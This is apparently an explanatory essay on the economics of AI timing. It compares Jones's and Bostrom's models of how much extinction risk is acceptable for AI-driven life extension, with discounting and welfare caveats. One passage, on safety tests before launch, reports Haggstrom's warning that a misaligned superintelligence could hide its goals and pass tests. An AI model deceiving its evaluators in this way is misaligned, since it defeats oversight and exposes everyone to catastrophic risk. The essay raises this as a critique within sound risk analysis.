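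## Does the prospect of longer life justify more risk?

A planner with γ of 2 or 3 turns down most gambles on growth because extra consumption soon adds very little utility. Hall and Jones argued that extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the years that extinction destroys.

Suppose AI creates a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction but also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. Each person's total chance of dying in a given year falls from 1% to 0.8%. Only the total matters to the planner in Jones's model, so this AI would be worth having even if it made nobody richer.

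### Halving the death rate

Jones also considers a case where all the danger comes at launch and a successful AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The first and last columns below give his cutoffs for 10% growth. The middle column applies his formula to an AI that lengthens life but leaves growth at 2%.

| γ | Faster growth only | Longer life only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
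| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, nearly all the tolerance for risk comes from longer life. Even an immediate singularity would raise the figures in the last column to only 30.4% and 26.9%.

The middle column stays close to 25% because halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of a constant flow of welfare from 50 years of that flow to 66.7. If extra consumption were worthless, the cutoff would be 1 − 0.015/0.020, or exactly 25%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so part of the gain from lower mortality goes to people not yet born. But the arithmetic would be the same for a planner who counted only the living and discounted their future by 1% a year.

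The result depends heavily on Jones's assumption that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. If the planner counts the end of humanity as a further loss, equal to all the welfare people would have had without AI, the 25% falls to 14%.

It also assumes that, apart from discounting, the hundredth extra year is as good as the first. Jones gives an example with no discounting in which everyone lives for a fixed number of years. If AI doubled that number, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that many people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He allows for this by making each additional year of life count for slightly less, using a curvature of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. That would lower the cutoff in Jones's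 example only to about 40%, so either people are more reluctant than these measurements suggest or they underestimate how good the bet is.

A more serious difficulty is that Jones's model assumes a 90-year-old is no more likely to die this year than a 20-year-old, so halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates climb steeply with age. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) fits an equation to American data in which the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age and doubles roughly every seven years. Halving that risk at every age would give a 40-year-old the risks of a 33-year-old, which adds about seven years of life. Doubling life expectancy, as in Jones's table, would require medicine to slow ageing drastically.

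A smaller gain would still justify a substantial risk. Without discounting, seven more years would be worth a 15% chance of immediate death to someone with 40 years left. If future years are discounted at 1% a year, the figure is about 12%.

### What economists think longer life is worth

Scott and his co-authors built on a model by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, which adds up what people would pay for better odds of survival at each age. By this method, the rise in life expectancy during the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million to the average American in 2000. Scott and colleagues estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. At a 2% interest rate, the larger sum equals $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of American GDP in 2019. *International gains to achieving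 healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the value of one extra year at 4% to 5% of GDP annually across a range of countries.

These sums depend heavily on health. A typical 40-year-old in the 2021 model would pay about $200,000 for an extra year of life if health kept declining as it does now, but over $400,000 for an extra year of good health with no change in lifespan. Later years are worth less because they are further away and people spend them in worse health. If only lifespan improves, the thirtieth extra year is worth $74,000 to the same person. If ageing slows, so that health improves as well, the first extra year is worth $334,000 and the thirtieth $190,000.

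By these estimates, ten years of slower ageing would be worth about $3.1 million to a 40-year-old. The model values that person's remaining life at around $11.5 million, so the gain would justify a risk of death of up to 21%. The national total averages about $900,000 for each living American, which would support a cutoff nearer 7%. Neither figure is independent evidence for Jones's result, because both start from the same prices that people put on tiny risks. But they show that even without radical life extension, the cutoff can exceed the 2% to 5% that growth alone would justify at a γ of 2 or 3.

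### The cost of a year's delay

If AI could save lives, delaying it would lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity. Suppose that AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its launch, and that each living person counts equally. A year's delay would then save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if the risk is high, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a 50% risk, it is about 0.4 points.

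Both assumptions make delay look less worthwhile. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even reduction in risk would also halve, to about 0.4 percentage points. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases without slowing their ageing, they might gain 10 years each, while the average person killed in a catastrophe would lose about 40. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore cuts the break-even reduction to a quarter of its value. With both changes, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,100. A planner who also counted future generations would accept the delay for an even smaller reduction.

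If AI stopped ageing, however, an 80-year-old could gain as many years as anyone else, and counting years would make little difference. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest if AI fulfils the most ambitious medical promises, which are also the most speculative.

Slow medical testing only partly weakens the argument. If treatments reach people ten years after launch, delaying the launch by a year still delays the treatments by a year, and the people who would have been saved in the first year of treatment die. Delay avoids these deaths only if medicine makes the same progress without the launch. A lag does make launching less attractive, since everyone faces the danger immediately and some people die before they can benefit. In Jones's model, with consumption gains ignored, a ten-year lag lowers the cutoff from 25% to 21%, and a 20-year lag lowers it to 18%.

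### Can AI lengthen life this much?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, and might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thought this less radical than it sounds, because life expectancy almost doubled during the twentieth century.

That precedent is weaker than it looks because much of the earlier rise came from saving children, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born in 23 rich countries between 1939 and 2000 will live. Between the 1900 and 1938 cohorts, life expectancy in the leading countries rose by 0.46 years per birth year. For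 later cohorts, the forecasts show it rising 37% to 52% more slowly, with no cohort living to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in survival before the age of five. In Switzerland, even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, each cohort would gain 0.32 years over the previous one, compared with 0.52 years in the earlier period.

There is no sign yet of a fixed limit to life expectancy, though. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracks 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days a year to 55 for men, and from 72 to 35 for women. Yet the regions with the highest life expectancy kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The general slowdown was associated with mortality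 between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. Other regions did better in the same years, so some of the lost progress seems recoverable without new science.

Forecasts like these extend past trends, so they can't rule out a technology with no precedent. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) mentions new medical treatments among the things that could prove them wrong. The forecasts are better evidence about life expectancy without powerful AI. They slightly strengthen the case for powerful AI, because a breakthrough would add more if ordinary progress is slowing.

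Whether biology allows such a breakthrough is disputed. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of life extension, points out that silencing a single gene can nearly double the lifespan of a worm. That result may not carry over to humans. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks and colleagues are not convinced by any of the prominent proposals, including reprogramming adult cells to a younger state. They argue that the body is so interconnected that inhibiting ageing without serious side effects would be extremely hard. However, doubts about what human researchers can do may not apply to an AI that is much better at biology.

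Even a very clever AI would need evidence from people to show that a treatment for ageing works. Such evidence is hard to get, even for metformin, a common diabetes drug. Scott and colleagues used results from a study of 41,204 diabetic men to calculate that treatment from the age of 75 would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.9 years. They cautioned that the benefit could be much smaller for people without diabetes, and that a large trial had yet to confirm the drug's efficacy. A new treatment could take a long time to prove, since a trial that measures survival has to wait for people to die. Better biological markers of ageing might shorten the wait, if researchers could show that the markers predict survival.

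Jones cites protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images as early examples of AI in medicine. These are useful steps towards treatments, but they aren't measured falls in death rates, so it seems best to assign a probability to a halving of mortality rather than assume it. If a successful AI had only a one-in-five chance of halving mortality, then ignoring consumption gains, the cutoff would fall from 25% to 6%.

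### Could narrow medical AI do the job?

All of Jones's cutoffs compare powerful AI with a world where mortality stays at 1% a year. If specialised medical AI that could not threaten humanity were able to halve mortality, general AI would add only faster growth. The cutoff would then fall from 29.0% to 4.3% with γ at 2, and from 26.5% to 1.6% with γ at 3. If the specialised AI achieved only half of that reduction in mortality, the cutoffs would be about 18% and 16%, respectively.

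A safe medical breakthrough would also make waiting much less dangerous. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Postponing superintelligence by 50 years would then add no more to their risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does today. People who could count on receiving the treatments would have less reason to hurry even before the treatments existed. But he thinks systems short of general AI are unlikely to produce large medical gains quickly, since medicines must pass long trials and then reach patients all over the world.

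But medicines designed by a superintelligence would face the same trials, unless it could predict their effects well enough to make testing unnecessary or governments relaxed the rules. If trials are the main obstacle, general AI has less of an advantage over narrow AI than Bostrom's argument requires. If the main obstacle is understanding how ageing works, the advantage could be large.

Treating diseases one at a time probably won't be enough. A person saved from cancer may soon die of heart disease, which is why Scott and colleagues found that reducing several diseases together was worth much more than the sum of the separate gains. The largest benefits come from slowing ageing itself, and that might require an AI able to do research across all of biology. Such a system might no longer be narrow enough to be safe.

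## When should superintelligence be launched if only people alive today count?

People alive today have the most to gain from an AI that could stop ageing, because without it nearly all of them will die within decades. In a working paper released in February 2026, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that counts only these people, and works out when it would be best to launch superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human).

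Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

### Launching now or never

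The simplest model leaves out waiting. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a one-time risk p of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

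which is true for any p below about 97%. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

Jones's cutoffs for a halved death rate are 25% to 30% with γ at 2 or 3. Bostrom's are higher mainly because he multiplies life expectancy by 35 instead of 2 and gives distant years full weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count for only about 33 and 40 years count for about 18, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%.

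The 97% figure is the level of risk at which a launch would leave average remaining life expectancy unchanged, even though there would be a 97% chance that everyone would die that day. Bostrom has told critics that he did not mean to call such a risk acceptable, but he is partly responsible for the misunderstanding because he titled his table of cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk". His wider claim is that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in one copy of the paper and "plausible" in another, although both are labeled version 1.0.

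### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a proportional rate k, so after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁.

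The first term is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years people live after a success.

The best moment to launch is when a further year of waiting would do as much harm as good. Let p be the risk at that moment. An extra year of waiting gives people one more year of ordinary life, and it cuts the risk by kp, which adds kp/m₁ years on average. It also brings a probability m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years. Setting the gains equal to the cost and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

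p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

The planner waits while the risk is above this threshold and launches once it has fallen that far. With Bostrom's figures, m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, and a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Rate of safety progress, k | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

At k = 1% the risk is already below the threshold, so the planner launches at once, with an even chance of killing everyone.

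Bostrom's own table has 9.4 years for 10% progress and 3.9 years for 50%. His formula is the same, but he measures progress as the share of the risk that disappears over a whole year. In his table, 50% means that the risk halves every year, which corresponds to a k of 69%. (One entry looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, his formula gives a wait of about 31 years, and the table has 14.3.)

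Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50% and a rate of progress, k, below about 2.4%, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If k is very high, the risk soon becomes small, so a short wait is enough. The longest optimal wait, at a k of about 8%, is under 10 years.

The threshold depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If people could expect to live 60 years after launch instead of 1,400, the threshold at k = 10% would fall from 19% to 6.7%, and the best wait would rise from 10 to 20 years.

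The best launch date also depends on how fast people are dying now. The model's constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right life expectancy, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year, when the real figure is about 0.75%. The model therefore greatly overstates deaths over the next decade, which makes waiting look worse than it is. With a death rate of 0.75% and k at 10%, the threshold would be about 6%. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right threshold is between 6% and 19%, and the best wait is longer than 9.5 years.

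### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds assumptions about what people value. This table gives his results for a starting risk of 50%. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left, and the last column gives the risk at launch under all of them.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less | Risk at launch |
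|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Now | Never | Now | Now | 50% |
| 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

Discounting at a rate ρ changes the launch threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k), so the planner waits for a lower risk. Most of the extra centuries are so far in the future that they count for almost nothing, while a catastrophe at launch would take away years that still count almost in full.

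A better life after the launch makes the planner launch earlier, but however good that life is, the threshold can't rise above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k). This limit is 35% when k is 10% and the discount rate is 3%. When the risk is above this limit, another year of safety work improves the chance of success by more than enough to make up for the year's deaths and the delay, and a better life after the launch makes success more important too. With no discounting, the limit would be 20%. Discounting therefore leads to an earlier launch if the new life is good enough, because an impatient planner dislikes waiting for it.

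In the next column, Bostrom applies a curvature of 0.26 to the total years of life, after adjusting them for quality and discounting them. This curvature is separate from the γ for consumption. Doubling the total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the planner becomes a little more cautious. Estimates of this curvature range from about 0.15 to 0.35, but using them here is an extrapolation, because nobody has had a real choice between 40 years and 1,400.

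When safety improves by 10% a year or more, assumptions such as the discount rate and the quality of life after superintelligence change the recommended wait before launch by a few years at most. With slower progress, they can reverse the advice. At 1% a year, discounting changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years, and also assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today changes it back to launching now. It is hard to see how anyone could know in advance whether life would be that much better.

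### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He assumes that the risk falls by only 5% or 10% a year while the system is still in development. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for five years after that, and by 2% a year from then on.

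Suppose that the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and it falls by 5% a year until the system exists. Bostrom's planner then pauses for 1.3 years before deployment, by which time the risk is about 20%. If the planner can also speed up development, it is best to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at deployment is then higher, at about 26%, but fewer people die while waiting. With Bostrom's death rate, someone alive today would have a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch, up from 68%. Bostrom therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a short pause before full deployment.

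The advice follows from Bostrom's assumption that a month of safety research achieves more once the system exists. This is plausible, but nobody has yet been able to test it on a superintelligence. His assumptions also largely determine the length of the pause. Across eight scenarios and seven starting risks, the planner pauses in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows down.

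The model also assumes that the system is harmless until deployment, even though researchers would already be running it and relying on its help. It assumes too that the first developer to build the system can stop, and can do so without the side effects that lead Bostrom to warn that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The length of the pause also depends on the death rate before launch. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80%, Bostrom's planner pauses for 2.2 years. If medicine developed without superintelligence had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the pause would be 7.4 years at a 3% discount rate and 22 years at 1.5%. If weaker AI systems had doubled the death rate, for example by helping people make bioweapons, the pause would be 1.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in mortality is more likely than a sudden fall. He doesn't estimate the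 probability of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, although one could change the best launch date by decades.

### Tests that turn a date into a policy

A real planner wouldn't know the risk. In Bostrom's last model, the risk when the system first exists could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, but systems with risks of 10% and 20% pass nine and eight tests in ten, so the tests are poor at telling those two apart.

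The planner now launches early if the system keeps passing tests and continues working on it if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's scenario where the system already exists and progress slows to 5% a year after the first 1.3 years, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to an average of about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. With tests, the wait averages 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

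If progress slows only to 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner still gains, because it can now launch safe systems sooner than dangerous ones.

These tests work only if dangerous systems fail them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, may understand its situation well enough to hide those goals. It would then pass more often than Bostrom assumes, and a run of passes could lead the planner to launch the most dangerous systems early.

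### If humanity is the patient

Bostrom cites a simpler timing model that Binder published in 2021. Binder's model uses nearly the same mathematics, but it counts the survival of humanity instead of the lives of individuals. Waiting exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, and a successful launch ends that risk. If the background hazard rate is δ, the planner should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

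p = δ/(δ + k).

With a δ of 0.1% a year and k at 10%, the threshold is about 1%. A starting risk of 50% takes 39 years to fall that far, compared with 9.5 years in Bostrom's model. Replacing δ with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% raises the threshold to 20%, almost exactly his answer. The thresholds differ by a factor of 20 because Bostrom uses each person's annual chance of dying, while δ is humanity's.

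Even the planner who cares only about humanity shouldn't wait for perfect safety. If the background risk never falls, something else will eventually cause extinction, so at some point launching becomes the better choice.

### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly objected to leaving out future people. Haggstrom calls the restriction a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer charges of recklessness by saying that he only worked out what one moral view implies, while readers may still conclude that rushing ahead is reasonable. Bostrom mentions existing people in his title and explains the restriction early on. He also notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays could be best for future generations if they lowered existential risk. He has told critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view a complete account of morality, and that it is useful to study one part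 of a complicated question at a time.

This seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less convincing for the comparison with surgery. The paper's abstract opens with that comparison as a plain statement about superintelligence, before mentioning whose interests count.

People alive today may also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to have little overall effect, because grandparents who want a later launch for the sake of the young are balanced by young people who want an earlier one for the sake of the old. Haggstrom points out that such concern still covers only people who already exist. Even a modest concern for humanity's future would change the date considerably. With a starting risk of 50% and k at 10%, launching after 9.5 years gives people about 900 more years on average. Launching after 20 years gives them about 810, but lowers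 the extinction risk from 19% to 7%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those extra years for that reduction in risk would wait about twice as long.

Bostrom has replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations in debt. This is good evidence that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but they can still be horrified at the thought of having no descendants.

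Another objection is that Bostrom's models treat a 20% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing a random fifth of humanity so that the others can live for centuries. This follows from a footnote in which he allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Most people would find the killing monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it might leave no survivors. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that the killing would also give victims and survivors very unequal lives. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out, and other omitted considerations may count against the launch.

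The models also include only two outcomes, a long life for everyone or death for everyone. A small group that controlled the AI might keep the treatments for itself, or rule everyone else permanently in conditions that some would consider worse than death. Accounting for such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk of extinction, and extra years of life would not compensate people living under that kind of rule.

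All the waiting times depend on k, the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. With a starting risk of 50%, a planner who believes k is 2% launches immediately, while one who believes it is 10% waits more than nine years. The formula gives little guidance to a planner who can't tell which is right. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and he expects that most people would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. He fears most that policymakers and the heads of AI companies will use Bostrom's paper as a guide.

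Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and acknowledges that the best date differs between old and young and between rich and poor. But he advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch, and companies in a race have a much stronger incentive to do the first than the second. In the five-year example, a company that developed the system immediately and skipped the pause would launch at a risk of 50% instead of 26%.

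## How do discount rates and future generations change the answer?

Bostrom's launch dates don't account for people not yet born. Jones's planner counts future people but gives less weight to later welfare. Lowering the discount rate makes this planner much more cautious in some cases and much more willing to take risks in others.

### What the discount rate contains

Jones's effective discount rate is ρ − b + m, where ρ is pure time preference (the rate at which welfare is discounted simply because it comes later), b is the birth rate, and m is the death rate. Jones gives a figure only for ρ − b, which is 1%. If the birth and death rates are both 1% a year, ρ is 2%.

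Jones leaves out the risk of extinction from causes that nobody can avoid. If that risk is 0.1% a year, next year's welfare is 0.1% less likely to exist, and even a planner with no time preference should give it that much less weight. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used this figure. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017) also use it in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, though they concede that there is little, if any, evidence for it.

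All of these rates apply to welfare. Money gets a larger discount because people in a growing economy become richer and gain less from each extra dollar. The additional discount is roughly γ times the growth rate, so with a γ of 2 and growth of 2%, a dollar loses about 4% of its weight each year even if the planner treats every generation equally.

### Why a patient planner may take more risk

Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and recalculates the risk cutoffs for an immediate singularity.

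| γ | Mortality unchanged: 1% | Mortality unchanged: −0.45% | Mortality halved: 1% | Mortality halved: −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI doesn't reduce mortality, a more patient planner is more cautious, because the gains from ordinary growth count for more. With γ = 2, those gains rise from half to 78% of the gains from a singularity. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero.

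If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. The effective discount rate falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it, which raises the present value of a constant flow of welfare from 182 years' worth to 2,000. This 11-fold increase justifies a 91% risk even if extra consumption is worth nothing.

This multiplication depends on births and deaths in the very distant future, which nobody can forecast. If births balance deaths before the launch, halving mortality makes the population grow by 0.5% a year forever, and this growth almost cancels out the planner's time preference. After 1,000 years there would be about 148 times as many people as today, and about 60% of the welfare that justifies the gamble would still be to come. The same numbers fit a planner with no time preference in a world with few births, where AI slows the population's decline from 0.55% a year to 0.05%.

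The 91% is also sensitive to small changes in the rate. Adding a background risk of 0.1% a year lowers it to 78%, and setting ρ − b to zero lowers it to 52%.

Jones anticipates the objection that his result needs a growing population. He replies with his example of doubled lifespans, which justify a risk of up to 50% without discounting. The same number of people are born every year in that example, so the population doubles once and then stops growing. He concludes that population growth is "not important". The cutoff is still very high without it, but the difference between 91% and 50% is substantial.

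In his formula, a rise in the birth rate also has the same effect as an equal fall in the death rate. An AI that left lifespans unchanged but raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would therefore justify the same risks, including the 91%. Few people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for a higher birth rate.

A bigger problem is that both of Jones's examples assume that a world without AI would never achieve the longer lifespans. Suppose that births are constant and that ordinary medicine would also double lifespans, but 100 years later than AI. For simplicity, assume the population doubles as soon as lifespans do. A planner with a discount rate of 2% would accept a risk of up to 43% to get the benefit early. A planner who discounted only for a background risk of 0.1% a year would accept up to about 5%, because the 100-year delay is a small part of the future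 at stake. A low discount rate favours taking the risk only if turning down AI means losing its benefits permanently or for a very long time.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that humanity will eventually settle other stars if it survives. His first argument seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

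Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Losing 1% of a billion years means losing 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of welfare, including that of possible future people, Bostrom reduces all of morality to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

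He says that some discounting of the future would not change the conclusion, but even a very low discount rate greatly reduces the figure of 10 million years. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about 10 years, and at 1% it is worth about one year. Unavoidable background risk during the delay has the same effect, which is why Binder's planner eventually launches even though its only goal is humanity's survival.

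Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view. For them, extinction would be bad because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life, which makes it comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, speed also matters, because delay makes them more likely to die of old age first. His 2026 paper weighs that risk against the risk of a catastrophe.

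A person-affecting view gives future people little protection, even though many people will be born whatever anyone does. Bostrom points out that large decisions change who meets whom and when they conceive children, so different choices lead to different people being born. Someone born after a reckless decision usually can't complain that a careful one would have been better for them, because they would not otherwise have existed.

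In Jones's model, a planner who counts only the living drops the birth rate, b, from the formula. Without pure time preference, this planner's effective discount rate is 1%, or 0.5% if AI halves mortality. With γ = 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.8% for a singularity if mortality stays the same, and up to 52% if it halves. Jones's low-discounting planner, who includes future generations, accepts up to 91%, so leaving them out doesn't always make a planner more willing to accept risk.

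### Should later welfare count for less?

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that pure time preference should be zero. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued for this in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). In their view, the date of a harm matters no more in itself than its location. People who discount often have other reasons, such as uncertainty or the expectation that later generations will be richer. Cowen and Parfit wanted analysts to account for those reasons directly, since they don't grow by a fixed percentage each year. Because discounting compounds, a rate of 1% a year makes one death now count as much as 22,000 deaths 1,000 years from now.

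The economist William Nordhaus defended discounting at the rates investors actually earn. The Paris School of Economics notes in *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?* that this was an important source of his disagreement with other climate economists. If investments return 5% a year, a dollar invested today becomes $131 in a century. A climate project that gave our descendants only $50 for each dollar spent would leave them worse off than the investment would.

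Investment returns are a strong reason to discount money, but they don't justify discounting extinction. An investment can compensate later generations for a hotter climate, but after extinction nobody would be alive to inherit it. Nordhaus's side can also argue that governments should respect their citizens' impatience. However, people's choices mostly reveal impatience about their own spending, and market returns reflect expected growth as well as impatience. Neither these choices nor market returns show how much the existence of later generations should count.

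Mogensen looks for a better defence of discounting in the special ties between people. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less, and perhaps a generation may favour its near successors in the same way. Parfit had objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may spend more on a daughter's schooling than on a stranger's, but may not gravely harm a stranger to pay for it. This objection is harder to apply to extinction, because the future people at stake would never exist to be harmed.

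*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate as an allowance for outcomes outside the model. The resulting rates are usually lower than those inferred from people's behaviour. For decisions about extinction, this seems a better reason to discount than market returns, because a model that covers centuries will leave out something that could make its predictions worthless.

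### One chance in ten, or one person in ten

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population, but there are several reasons to think extinction is worse.

Jones's model assumes that a population never recovers from losing a tenth of its members, because the survivors multiply at the same rate as before and every later generation is a tenth smaller. Alexandrie and Eden's work on lasting effects gives this assumption some support. If extra births instead made up the loss steadily over 50 years, a 10% chance of extinction would be about 2.7 times as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population at an effective discount rate of 2%, and about 40 times as bad at 0.1%.

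People may also be averse to catastrophe itself, preferring a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Suppose a planner values outcomes by the square root of the share of people who survive. A certain loss of 10% of the population scores √0.9, or about 0.95, while a 10% chance of losing everyone scores 0.9 on average. The planner would consider that gamble as bad as the certain death of 19% of the population, since √0.81 is also 0.9.

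Applying the same square root to total welfare lowers Jones's γ = 2 cutoff from 7.1% to 3.6% without mortality gains, and from 30.4% to 16.6% with them. The 91.2% cutoff falls only to 70%, because catastrophe aversion of this strength can't offset a future that is 11 times as valuable.

Aversion to catastrophe can conflict with fairness. Suppose one policy is certain to kill one of two people, and everyone knows which one. Another policy gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The second policy is fairer and has the same expected number of deaths, but it has a one-in-four chance of killing both.

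Catastrophe aversion can also produce discounting without any bias against later generations. Bommier and Zuber (2008) examine this connection in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* Suppose the world will last for either one generation or two, with equal probability, and each generation has one unit of welfare. An ordinary utilitarian gives a small gain to the second generation half the weight of a gain to the first, because the second has only a 50% chance of existing. A planner who maximizes the expected square root of total welfare gives it only 41%, because a gain to the first generation also helps if the world ends early, when total welfare is lowest and the planner values extra welfare most.

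Data on ordinary saving may not show which kind of planner a model should use. In *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) compared a planner who has pure time preference with one who has none but is averse to risk in total welfare. Both fit the same economy as long as pollution cannot cause a collapse. According to Méjean and colleagues, the choice between them greatly affects how much pollution society should prevent once a collapse is possible.

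### Is a larger future population better?

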